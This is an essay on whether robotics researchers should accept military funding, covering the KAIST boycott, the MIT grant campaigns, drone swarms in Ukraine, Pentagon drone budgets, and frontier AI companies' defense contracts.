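Vijay Kumar accepted the $5 million SWARMS grant. As it began in 2005, he told The Pennsylvania Gazette, Penn's alumni magazine, that if a 911 call came from a building, he wanted to send "an army of these guys" to surround it and report what was going on. He also wanted the robots to carry large objects together, as ants do with food. Of the drawbacks, he said, "I'd prefer not to worry about those things."

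The remark sounds more evasive than it probably was. The magazine's writer had brought up films in which robots turn on their creators, so Kumar was dismissing science fiction, and he had acknowledged in Penn's announcement that year that the research had an obvious military application. His choice of emergency is more revealing, because robots would need much the same abilities for it as for a military task. Twelve years later, DARPA's OFFSET program sought swarms that could surround a building with drones so that infantry could isolate it.

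KCUR (2014), a public radio station in Kansas City, reported that it was hard to find an academic roboticist who had never taken military funding.

### Refusing it

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, refused military funding. He studied cognitive maps, the mental pictures that people and robots build of the places they move through. After he finished his doctorate in the late 1970s, the only agency interested in supporting this work wanted to build smart cruise missiles, so he switched to AI in medicine. He continued to refuse military money as a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and later at Michigan.

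Kuipers is a pacifist, but he doesn't think all military research is bad. In *Make Robots Not War*, a Village Voice article from about 2003, he said that defense agencies support a good deal of "valuable and virtuous" work. He turns down even that money because he regards refusal as a testimony, which "has to be clear and visible to be useful," he said in a statement printed in Trinity News, a Dublin student newspaper. Taking the harmless grants and declining the others would not send a clear message.

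He also thinks that harmless grants lead gradually to military work, as he had watched happen to colleagues. In his account, a professor starts on a project that is completely fine. When the grant comes up for renewal, students depend on it, and the program officer asks only that the proposal use a military example. At the next renewal, money for pure research is short, but the agency can still support the laboratory if it works on applications that the military needs. Later the professor visits commanders to convince them that the invention will help in the field. After a decade or two, Kuipers said, "you have become a different person."

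Kumar's laboratory at Penn took part in the Fort Benning demonstration before it won the SWARMS grant for basic theory, so Penn's history only partly fits this plausible account.

Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who built a robot controlled by living rat neurons, turned down Sandia National Laboratory and lived on grants from civilian agencies such as the National Institutes of Health. His father had worked on a radar that was meant to map Venus and was later used to steer cruise missiles. Potter knew that the Pentagon could read his papers anyway, but he thought the military would earn credit for his work by paying him, and he could withhold that credit by refusing its money.

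Illah Nourbakhsh has refused military money at Carnegie Mellon, where the Pentagon supplies a large share of the research budget. He, Kuipers and Potter are not mainly swarm researchers. It is hard to find a swarm roboticist who has publicly refused all military funding. Marco Dorigo of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, a co-author of the founding book of swarm intelligence, probably comes closest. He joined a boycott over autonomous weapons in 2018.

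### Setting conditions

Emily Hamner, a recent graduate who worked for Nourbakhsh, told The Village Voice that she might take a military job if she thought the project's benefits outweighed the potential harm. She doubted that she would take one that involved "training a shooting robot to recognize human targets." Hyo-sang Shin, who led the EuroSWARM project at Cranfield, drew the line at drones that fire without a human decision.

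These conditions are sensible, but they would exclude very little swarm research. Software that recognizes people is easy to identify as part of a weapon, unlike methods for keeping thirty drones from colliding or agreeing on where each one goes. Hamner could have accepted work on SWARMS, on the Army's DCIST alliance and on most of OFFSET without breaking her own rule. A condition on use is also hard to enforce after publication, since researchers can't control what readers do with their work.

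### Four reasons for accepting

A common defense is that the work is basic research, which is not aimed at any particular use, and that people are responsible only for uses they intend or can specifically foresee. On this view, someone who proves a theorem about robot teams with Army funding is not responsible for a weapon that somebody else builds with it.

In 2024, MIT students campaigning against research with Israeli military funding wrote in the student newspaper about Daniela Rus, who directs the university's computer science and AI laboratory. The newspaper retracted the article. Its publisher, Montemayor (2024), explained in *NOTICE* that the US government paid for the research under a partnership with Israel's defense ministry. The research was basic science on coresets, small samples that stand in for large sets of data, and Montemayor wrote that it could not be deployed in drones,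 contrary to the students' claim. In *Dorm Spam Response to Sally 07/09/25* (2025), an open letter to the campus, campaigners answered with passages from Rus's papers, which they said had obvious military applications. Both sides could be right, since a method can be general mathematics while the paper about it names surveillance as a use. Papers may include such uses for the reason Kuipers gave, that sponsors like a military example.

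Potter kept an objection to the whole defense on his bulletin board, adapted from the Australian philosopher John Passmore. The objection was that scientists who take Navy money are cheating if they know the work will be useless to the Navy, and must take responsibility for the outcome if they know it will be useful. Peter Singer, who writes about military robots, made the same point to KCUR with the story of a researcher who was building a baseball-playing robot on a Navy contract and insisted it had nothing to do with war. Singer asked how different tracking a fly ball is from tracking a missile. The Pentagon asks for military relevance in its calls for basic research, which supports his point.

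One reply to Passmore is that researchers often don't know whether their work will be useful, and that a result such as neighbor averaging can be useful to everyone at once. But a better reply may be to accept the responsibility. Douglas Osheroff, a Nobel laureate in physics, worked as a student on infrared images of the center of the galaxy, which the Air Force wanted as a background against which incoming missiles would stand out. He knew this and thought the work was good for both science and defense. He defended the military use itself, so others can debate it on its merits.

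In *The implicated scientist* (2026), Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, two AI researchers in Montreal, add an objection that Osheroff's answer doesn't meet. They borrow the term "implicated subject" from the scholar Michael Rothberg, who uses it for people who contribute to a harmful system or benefit from it without controlling it. They argue that a grant for basic research, whatever its results, brings the university and the military closer and makes it easier for people and knowledge to move between them. The Army's choice of its swarm team fits this argument, since the judges scored applicants partly on training students for defense-relevant research.

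Another defense is that others would do the work anyway. It assumes that someone equally capable would do it about as soon, and that refusing is pointless if the result is the same. The first assumption is strong for swarm theory, since researchers reached neighbor averaging by separate routes and the Army would probably have found another team if Penn had refused. It is weaker for people with rare experience, such as Timothy Chung when DARPA hired him.

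The moral claim is weaker too, because it would excuse anyone with a small, replaceable part in something terrible. It also doesn't apply to Kuipers, who refuses in order to send a message and never claimed that his refusal would stop a missile. But his message needs people to act on it, and few have followed his example.

The physicist Peter Zimmerman used the same reasoning to argue for accepting the money. He opposed the missile shield known as Star Wars, but advised friends to take its funding and do useful physics with it so that it wouldn't be wasted. His argument works only if the sponsor gets little for its money, which Passmore called cheating.

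Some researchers say that the work saves lives. This justifies a project only if the technology can reduce deaths and the armed forces use it to do so. One example of such technology is a swarm that scouts ahead of troops, as EuroSWARM's could. A Navy research officer gave The Village Voice safer examples, such as artificial blood and sensors that would warn of a chemical attack in the New York subway. The article's writer suggested that guided missiles had spared civilians whom older bombs would have killed.

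Researchers who make a weapon more accurate don't control how often an army fires it. *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think* (Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan, 2019) cites counts by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of nearly 7,000 American drone strikes up to 2019, which killed between 8,000 and 12,000 people, 700 to 1,800 of them civilians. These counts don't show whether more accurate weapons save lives, because nobody knows how many people would have died if the United States had used other weapons, or none. Advocates also say that autonomous robots should, in principle, make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Scientific American's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?* reports that Singer expected the robots to make some mistakes, and asked who would answer for a war crime. That question is harder to answer for a swarm, because even its designers can't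 fully predict its group behavior. The argument that military research saves lives is most convincing for products that themselves protect people, such as chemical sensors, and less so for coordination software, which drone owners can use for whatever they want to do.

The last of the four arguments, that it is better to be inside, assumes that insiders can see what a sponsor is planning, that the sponsor will listen to them, and that they will keep their own judgment. Kuipers's slope is an argument against the last assumption. The roboticists Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan have some evidence on the same point from the National Science Foundation's robotics program, which they approve of. The program changed who worked with whom, and 22 percent of the co-author pairs it funded had never written together before. They ask why military agencies, which also have agendas, would influence researchers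 any less. They add that scientists lend a sponsor some of their own reputation.

Academics can also influence the military, and professors probably helped to shape the Army's swarm topic. But public accounts of Perdix, OFFSET and DCIST don't seem to describe any academic who got a military use ruled out. This may have happened in unrecorded meetings, but without an example, the argument that academics can limit how an army fights has the least evidence behind it.

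### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), South Korea's leading technical university, opened a center for defense AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Reports differed on the center's purpose. Fortune (2018) cited local news of plans for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. The trade publication C4Defence listed a command system, navigation for unmanned submarines, aviation training and object tracking, with 25 KAIST researchers taking part.

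On April 4, more than fifty AI and robotics researchers from thirty countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control." *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces their letter. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organized the boycott, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Kuipers and Dorigo. Kuipers's own position is stricter than the letter's, since he refuses all military money. Dorigo's signature committed him to opposing only one kind of weapon, so he could still take a defense grant for other work.

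KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied within a day that the university intended to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Walsh said this left "some questions unanswered" (Crowder, 2018). Shin also pledged that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity," including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers called off the boycott on April 9.

The boycott won the promise its signatories had asked for in five days, and they gave up almost nothing to get it. They hadn't asked KAIST to close the center or to stop working with arms makers, and KAIST kept working with them. In August 2020 its AI school signed a three-year agreement with Hanwha Systems that promised the school's students preference for internships and jobs, according to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. KAIST's security institute lists 2021 agreements with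 Hanwha's space business and the South Korean Air Force. Another Hanwha company later opened a laboratory on campus for military unmanned vehicles that can navigate despite jamming, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*.

KAIST then moved into swarms, and by July 2025 it was running a Defense Intelligent Swarm Systems Research Center, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate*. The arms maker LIG Nex1 was working there on central software for swarms, joint combat by crewed and uncrewed systems, and surveillance and interception. KAIST's new president, Lee Kwang-hyung, praised swarms for "combat efficiency and cost reduction."

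Nothing in these reports clearly breaks the 2018 promise. The boycotters didn't define meaningful human control in their letter, and the phrase is especially vague for swarms. One operator might approve each strike, or approve a list of targets that fifty drones then divide among themselves, and a university could call either one human control.

### Open letters and a campus campaign

The boycott grew out of a 2015 open letter released by Walsh and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Thousands of researchers signed the letter, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments had begun to discuss such weapons at the United Nations, in a forum that decides by consensus, so a few states could block what most were ready to accept. In January 2022, Robohub reported that the talks had failed to agree on a ban. Later that year it published an open letter against putting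 weapons on general-purpose robots, which did not cover drones designed for war.

No swarm program seems to have changed because of these letters or the KAIST boycott. The Pentagon flew its Perdix swarm a year after the 2015 letter, and DARPA launched OFFSET the year after that. The European Defence Fund's ban on funding lethal autonomous weapons comes closest to a result. Researchers' letters may have helped bring it about, but unarmed swarms and swarms under human control are still eligible for funding.

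The campaign at MIT targeted a swarm project. Students and staff searched the university's grant software and found more than $3.7 million in funding from Israel's defense ministry since 2015, according to The Intercept's *MIT Shuts Down Internal Grant Database* (2025). One of the funded projects was "Autonomous Robotic Swarms: Distributed Coordination and Perception." Spending on it since 2022 had come to just over $130,000, according to *MIT lashes out at students and faculty*, an article from BRICUP, a British group that campaigns for an academic boycott of Israel. That is very little compared with the Army's DCIST award, but the campaigners objected to the sponsor.

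In April 2024 MIT's graduate student union voted overwhelmingly to demand that the university cut its research ties with the Israeli military. The chancellor's office replied that only three contracts were active, worth $180,000 in all. It said there were "compelling reasons" not to end agreements that individual professors had lawfully made. Campaigners pointed out that MIT had ended its partnerships with the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2020, after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

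One MIT professor, the civil engineer Markus Buehler, gave up an Israeli military grant in the summer of 2025, shortly after a student group publicized it on Instagram, according to The Intercept's *MIT Professor Cancels Israeli Military Grant After Student Pressure* (2025). The Intercept didn't describe his grant as funding a swarm project, and nobody has reported that the swarm project ended early. MIT's president defended the other researchers. The university also closed off the grant software and stopped publishing its annual list of research sponsors, which it said brought its reporting into line with federal requirements. These changes make it harder for students choosing a laboratory at MIT to find out who funds it.

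### What researchers notice about a sponsor

Nobody appears to have surveyed swarm researchers about military work, so the evidence on what influences them comes from related groups. Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa (2024), in *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics*, studied 21 first-year doctoral students at the University of Genoa. The students read a story about a drone expert who joins a rescue after an earthquake, and wrote down any ethical problems they saw. In the opening scene, a private company that paid for the expert's drones keeps pressing the team to try them on real missions, although they still have faults.

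Twenty of the 21 students saw a problem in this scene, and all twenty mentioned safety. Only four also mentioned the pressure from the sponsor, although it was part of the scene and the students had been asked to look for ethical issues. One of the four observed that the company's money had made the research possible. The sample was small, and only three students had any previous training in ethics. The sponsor was a company and the drones were for rescue, so the results don't show how students feel about armies. If students elsewhere are similar, many who join a defense-funded laboratory may never ask themselves the question that Kuipers asked, and so never make a choice.

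In surveys, few AI professionals reject military work outright. RAND's respondents were uniformly uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised, but most were willing to work on some Pentagon projects, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. CSET's earlier survey, *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, covered 160 people at American AI companies. Axios reported in *AI talent appears open to working on defense* that nearly 40 percent were neutral about Pentagon-funded AI projects and 38 percent were positive. According to CSET, 7 percent felt extremely negative. The most common reasons for declining were unease about how the Pentagon would use the technology and fear of causing harm.

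People in CSET's survey were more willing to work on a project if it had humanitarian uses or if the money went only to basic research. Universities usually present swarm grants in these terms, as Penn did with DCIST, and the survey suggests that such announcements attract people who would be put off by a list of combat uses. The respondents worked in industry, though, and a professor whose laboratory already depends on Pentagon money may answer differently.

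### What refusing costs

American engineering professors who refuse military funding give up much of the federal money in their fields. Kuipers also had to stop working on cognitive maps to find another sponsor. Steven Aftergood, a policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, told The Village Voice that in many fields there was no alternative, and that most people can't afford to exclude an entire agency. Refusing may be getting more expensive in other countries too. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia note that Canada, where they work, plans to increase defense research by 85 percent.

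They advise researchers to seek civilian grants, foundation money and ethical industry partners, but admit that not everyone can. They say those who must take military money should look together for ways to "sabotage" the military's aims. Few people whose salary depends on the next grant renewal will do that. A tenured professor can drop a grant without losing the job. A professor without tenure needs grants to pay the students whose papers help earn tenure, and a doctoral student usually works on whatever the adviser has money for.

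Protest carries even greater risks. Police arrested at least ten MIT students after demonstrations in May 2024, and the university suspended several others and barred them from campus, which cut them off from their housing and meal plans. Foreign students could also lose their right to stay in the United States, which depends on being enrolled. They can work on open, military-funded research but face the greatest risk if they object to it.

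Accepting military funding can also harm researchers, mostly by damaging their reputations. MIT's leaders condemned "harassment, intimidation and targeting" of professors whose research the campaigners had singled out, and the student newspaper cited hostility toward Rus as a reason for its retraction. Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan warn that researchers can hardly escape a scandal over a sponsor, even if their own work was harmless. So far, though, this has affected a few prominent professors with secure positions, while refusing hurts any researcher who needs a grant.

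Kuipers became a department chair and Nourbakhsh a well-known roboticist, so refusal doesn't have to end a career. But reporters find the people who refused and stayed in robotics. Hamner said that if work on killer robots were the only way to make a living in robotics, she would look for a job in another part of computer science. Researchers who left for that reason would no longer be counted as roboticists, which would make the field look more united than it had been.

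## How much of today's military drone swarms comes from university research

The arguments about taking defense money mostly assume that university research ends up in weapons. If armed forces could have built their drone swarms just as soon without that research, a professor's decision to accept or refuse a grant changes very little. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to test the assumption. Ukraine was using small groups of coordinated drones in combat, and the Pentagon had asked Congress for billions of dollars for machines that work together.

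### Two accounts from before the war

*The Role of Civilian Innovation* (Verbruggen 2019) questions a common claim in debates about autonomous weapons, that civilian research would make them easy to build. Some people wanted a quick ban for that reason, and others thought it made a ban hopeless. Verbruggen argues that research on technology transfer suggests armed forces find civilian technology harder to obtain and use than people assume. Even when an army gets the technology, somebody has to adapt it to military standards and develop the purely military parts. IRW, a research program on remote warfare at Utrecht University, quotes her remark that nobody can take a finished program, rename a few variables and "add a machine gun to it." Obtaining the technology is also difficult because civilian and defense companies do business differently and have few personal contacts, and many civilian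 engineers resist cooperating.

She expected the barriers to vary between countries. In Israel, where conscription means that 90 percent of technology workers are veterans, civilian engineers already understand what soldiers need, and cooperation is fairly easy.

*Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the relevant innovation among universities, government laboratories and companies. Universities supply basic knowledge, ideas and trained people, but seldom go beyond applied research. At the time, civilian industry was in the lead, especially internet companies and carmakers, which spent far more on research than arms makers did. Arms makers remained essential because military robots have to cope with rough terrain and an enemy who tries to deceive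 them, while engineers can often map a civilian robot's surroundings in advance.

Boulanin ranked universities by how many papers they published, which he admitted was an imperfect measure. Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, MIT and Berkeley came out near the top, but a publication count doesn't measure whether anybody used the results. His list of the research areas behind autonomy is more useful for judging what universities contributed to swarms. Cooperation among machines is only one of its eleven entries, which also include computer vision, planning and machine learning. A university could therefore contribute a lot to a drone swarm without doing any swarm research, since even a complete theory of swarming would cover only a small part of the technology a drone needs.

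He also found that civilian and military research look much alike until the development stage, when the customer's requirements come in. If so, the university contribution to a weapon should be mainly ideas and people, which are the hardest to trace.

### Massed drones and small swarms in Ukraine

Most drones in the war in Ukraine don't belong to a swarm. Ukraine allocated around 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in the newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia sends large numbers of Shaheds, long-range drones that crash into their targets. By the Ukrainian military's own count, Ukrainian air defenses destroyed 4,859 drones of this family in October 2026 (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Neutralizes Nearly 5,000 Russian Shahed Drones in October, General Staff Says*, 2026). Such attacks can overwhelm defenses by numbers alone. These counts give no evidence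 that the drones adjusted to one another, so they are best classed as massed drones rather than a swarm.

Some of these drones need no pilot, but that alone does not make them a swarm. Kryzhanivska reported on December 5, 2026, that Russia had struck Kyiv three days earlier with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Some Russian designs can find, select and hit a target without an operator. A drone that selects its own target is still working alone unless it takes account of the others, for example by skipping a tank that another drone has already picked.

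In a 2021 commentary, which the think tank Beyond the Horizon republished, Verbruggen doubted reports of drone swarms and told readers not to expect a real one "any time soon." News coverage had described swarms over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and in a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy, but she wrote that people had piloted or programmed those drones one by one. American engineers had tried something closer to a swarm in December 2020, in the Golden Horde program. Two weapons with swarming software chose among preset behaviors according to the situation, and the test ended with a bomb hitting the wrong target.

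The best-documented combat use since then involves software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. The software links drones of different makes. Founder Serhii Kupriienko said in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that the drones can pass targets to one another, choose the drone with the right payload for each, and film the damage afterward. He also said the software had cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three: a navigator, a planner and a drone operator. Humans still select targets and authorize strikes, according to The Kyiv Independent.

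Kupriienko counted more than 70,000 operations by September 2025, and a report a month later gave 82,000 combat missions. Both figures come from the company and don't show how many missions involved several drones working together. A typical deployment in 2025 used only three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. The operator marked out an area and ordered strikes on targets in the scout's video, and the software decided when each bomber would act. The company had tested up to 25 drones together and was preparing a test of 100.

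Swarmer's drones share information and adjust to one another, so they count as a drone swarm in the military sense. Swarm roboticists, who have made a thousand robots cooperate without an operator, would probably call three drones with a human crew a multi-robot system. Verbruggen's forecast therefore held longer under her strict definition than under the looser one, by which swarms reached the battlefield within about four years.

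### What the Pentagon is buying

The Pentagon's recent programs also began by aiming for large numbers of drones. Replicator, launched in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of small, highly autonomous drones by August 2025. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) reports that Replicator missed that goal and that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the article calls essentially a rebranding, took over its work.

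The new group then turned to coordination, and on January 13, 2026, it launched a contest with the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million in awards for software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Until then, according to Breaking Defense (2026), each drone had needed at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. That was still the usual practice more than twenty years after the Army began funding the forerunners of swarm theory at Penn, and four years after one person had directed 174 robots in DARPA's OFFSET program.

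The contest borrows OFFSET's sprints, but companies that fail a sprint drop out, and those that succeed are to move straight into follow-on contracts. OFFSET's contractors had to look for a military buyer after their last demonstration, whereas the Navy and the autonomous warfare group have sponsored this contest from the start. DIU gave companies twelve days to apply, which favors those that already had a product. Two of Elon Musk's companies applied, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which put the contest's planned length at six months.

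It has taken longer. The Pentagon announced on November 19, 2026, that the program had advanced and that it would publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). There is no public record yet of which software won or where its methods came from.

The money is now far beyond anything that went to university research. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 contains $53.6 billion for what it calls the Drone Dominance initiative, a much broader heading than the $1.1 billion competition with the same name. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives the breakdown:

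| Item in the fiscal 2027 request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defenses against unmanned systems | 14.4 |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |

Collaborative autonomy, the item closest to swarms, would get about 8 percent of the requested money, though Congress may approve less. That is still more than 800 times the average yearly cost of the Army's DCIST research alliance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants a one-time addition of roughly $50 billion to build millions of autonomous weapons. This money mostly buys small, inexpensive drones. One Army purchase covers about 340,000 of them over two years for $1 billion, or less than $3,000 each.

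Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to speed up the adoption of unmanned systems across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to improve the machines together in quick cycles. An interim team called Project Agincourt has until October 1, 2027, to set up the command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team must consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and nominate a commander by January 7. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the team's leaders wrote that the defense secretary could delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

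### Three systems and their origins

Coordination software is the first place to look for university swarm research. Swarmer's software has flown in combat, and Auterion's Nemyx is on the market. The Dutch company Avalor AI is a useful third case because researchers have studied its origins.

Swarmer is privately funded. Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded the company in May 2023 and had raised $17.9 million by October 2025, mostly from American funds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025). Before the full-scale invasion, Kupriienko led the Ukrainian artificial intelligence department of Ring, Amazon's smart doorbell maker, according to The Air Current. That experience was commercial and probably included video analysis. He said he wanted to build a distributed operating system for robots, "Skynet with ethical principles in place."

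Penn and its partners had planned research on operating systems for swarms ten years earlier, in the TerraSwarm center, but the similarity to Swarmer's work isn't evidence of a connection. Swarmer hasn't published its code, and nothing public connects either founder to a swarm laboratory. A photo caption in Euromaidan Press dates the first swarm tests to 2020, three years before the company existed. If the date is right, the company's public account leaves out this earlier work.

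Auterion's Nemyx has a much stronger university link, but it concerns a different part of the drone. The company's co-founder, Lorenz Meier, and its PX4 autopilot both came out of ETH Zurich. The origin of the swarm function is unknown.

Avalor AI grew out of Project SPEAR, according to a study by Lauren Gould, Linde Arentze and Marijn Hoijtink that IRW summarizes. The Dutch defense ministry organized the project in 2019 to develop drone swarms that would accompany the ground robots of the Estonian company Milrem. The other participants were the Dutch army's robotics unit, the small hardware company Tective, and TNO, a public institute for applied research. No university is among the named partners, and TNO resembles Germany's Fraunhofer institutes more than a university. It is less clear whether anyone has used Avalor's software in combat. IRW's *Dutch AI start-ups will soon swarm the Ukraine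 battlefield* reports that a ministry delegation took AI companies to Ukraine to sign military contracts, but it does not list the contracts.

| System | Money | People | Design or code | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | Private, mostly American funds | Chief executive from Amazon | Not public | No record |
| Nemyx | Private investors and Pentagon contracts | Founder from ETH Zurich | Autopilot from ETH Zurich; origin of swarm function unknown | No record |
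| Avalor AI | Dutch defense ministry project | No record | Project with a public research institute | No record |

The last column is empty mainly because companies don't usually cite the papers they use, as scientists are expected to, and have some motive for not disclosing them. The table shows that universities supplied an autopilot and its inventor, but the empty column doesn't mean they supplied no ideas.

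### Phones, hobby drones and soldiers

Much of the rest of a modern military drone came from consumer industry. Boulanin credits the smartphone boom with making batteries, chips, cameras, satellite receivers and motion sensors smaller, better and cheaper. Drones need all of these parts, and their falling prices helped make hobby drones possible. Microsoft's Kinect game controller similarly provided a cheap 3D scanner for robots that have to map their surroundings. Armed groups saw the potential of commercial drones early, and Islamic State was dropping munitions from modified ones by 2016.

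The largest contribution in Ukraine came from the soldiers who use the drones, a group that SIPRI's three-way division leaves out. In *User Innovation in Military Drone Development*, Berthelsen and Hartmann (2026) studied press coverage from January 2022 to July 2025, along with Ukrainian and Western reports, and found that frontline troops modified drones, worked out new uses for them and sometimes built new types. Many of these soldiers had been engineers or programmers before the war, and the army set up workshops near the front to help them. It also let units experiment without asking permission and sent new equipment to the units that used drones best.

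Companies then mass-produced the soldiers' inventions. Some made standard parts that units could combine as they liked. Others sold add-on modules, basic drones for soldiers to customize, or products based on tactics that soldiers had invented. Producers trained drone crews, sent staff to live with units, and hired veterans. Swarmer's software fits this market well because it can run on many makes of drone.

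Berthelsen and Hartmann started from a theory about inventive users and relied largely on journalists, who write more about soldiers modifying drones than about the origins of the software. They acknowledge that wartime controls on information make the reporting selective. Their study is good evidence that soldiers drove the adaptation of drones, but it provides less evidence about coordination software, which is harder to develop at the front.

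Ukraine's experience supports Verbruggen's reasoning even where it departs from her forecast. The barriers she described are mostly social, and the war removed them. Mobilization put programmers next to people with military problems, much as conscription does in Israel, and few needed persuading to cooperate. The barriers remained where those pressures were missing, as in the United States, where the Pentagon missed Replicator's deadline despite having more money than Ukraine.

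Adapting the technology also remains difficult, as Verbruggen expected, and relying on a company creates other problems. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, the version of SpaceX's satellite network for government users, disrupted Ukrainian crews who were intercepting Russian drones. Every mission that used the service reportedly failed after three days of restrictions.

The Pentagon has funded research on drone coordination since the 1990s, and the battlefield now influences its thinking too. Emil Michael, its research chief, said at an industry event in 2025 that watching drones act in coordination in Ukraine had "changed how we think."

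### Would swarms have arrived without the universities?

The dates suggest that militaries would have developed drone swarms without university research. Control theorists had explained neighbor averaging by 2003 and had a standard survey of consensus by 2007, but coordinated drones became common in combat reports only in the mid-2020s. If a lack of theory had been holding armies back, swarms should have appeared much sooner. In the meantime, drones became cheaper, small computers improved, and a war began in which one side was short of soldiers. The theory may still have been necessary, but if academics had not developed it, others would have had about twenty years to do so.

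The tasks in current use are also simple. Three drones can be paired with three targets in six ways, and a cheap computer can compare them all. With 25 of each, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ pairings, too many to check one by one, but a textbook method from the 1950s finds the best one in a fraction of a second. The method needs one computer with the positions of all the drones and targets. A crew with such a computer and a working link can coordinate a small group of drones without any swarm theory. Even OFFSET's contractors, who knew the academic literature, relied on central components.

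Military interest in swarms also did not depend on academic research. The Air Force had announced a swarm of munitions by 1998, before swarm robotics had become a distinct field. A military that wanted drones to cooperate could have hired engineers to work out how.

The best counterargument is that engineers don't really start from nothing. A start-up that writes swarm software in 2023 begins with free autopilots, free robot software, thousands of papers and employees who learned control theory at a university. Berthelsen and Hartmann found that soldiers' inventions depended on what the soldiers already knew. Without the published work, a company would have to find out for itself which methods fail, such as steering every drone toward the center of the whole group. Each discovery is small, but a team at war has little time to make them.

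PX4 is the strongest evidence for this view. The hobbyists behind ArduPilot built their autopilot without a university laboratory, and it was good enough for Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian air bases. But ArduPilot had also adopted circuit boards and a message format from the Zurich students, so it too contains some university work. Without PX4, cheap autonomous drones would almost certainly still have arrived, but probably somewhat later and at a higher price.

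University training is harder to replace than university swarm research. Ukraine's inventive soldiers and Swarmer's programmers needed engineering skills that people mostly learn at universities. But they would have learned the same mathematics and programming without academic research on robot swarms. If their education counted as a contribution of swarm robotics, almost any modern weapon would count as a product of academic research.

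Without academic swarm research, small groups of cooperating drones like Swarmer's would probably have reached the battlefield at about the same time, or a year or two later, because they need little coordination. This estimate is weaker for larger groups. Kupriienko wants hundreds of drones in a swarm, and Meier says that Nemyx can support that many. If jamming splits a group of that size into pieces, no single computer has every drone's position, and the drones have to reach agreement over whatever links remain. Murray, Jadbabaie and their colleagues worked on this problem with military grants, so a swarm of hundreds will draw much more on university research than a group of three.

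## What the swarm case suggests for frontier AI research

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and the research that produces them. Like swarm robotics, it grew partly out of published university research and has both civilian and military uses, but it reached armed forces much faster. Coordinated drones became common in combat reports about twenty years after control theorists worked out the basic mathematics. Anthropic released Claude to the public in 2023, and the Pentagon began using it in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

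Much of the difference comes from who does the development. After a university team publishes a swarm algorithm, somebody else has to turn it into software, put it on a drone and persuade a military service to buy it, usually with a new sponsor at each step. A frontier AI company does the research, builds the product and sells it, and an officer can start using a chatbot without any new code. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited a Pentagon statement that more than 1.3 million of its employees had used AI tools within five months. She complained that the Pentagon's only evidence of success was the amount of use. Much of that use was presumably office work, and weapons still need the military adaptation that slowed swarms.

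### Investors instead of grants

Swarm robotics grew with public money, much of it from the military. Engineering professors who refused Pentagon grants gave up access to about half of the federal funding in their fields. Frontier AI companies depend on private investors. In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

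In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop uses of AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI's defense contracts came to $200 million, according to The Decoder, more than seven times the value of the Army's DCIST award to Penn and its partners but less than 0.2% of what OpenAI raised in a single round.

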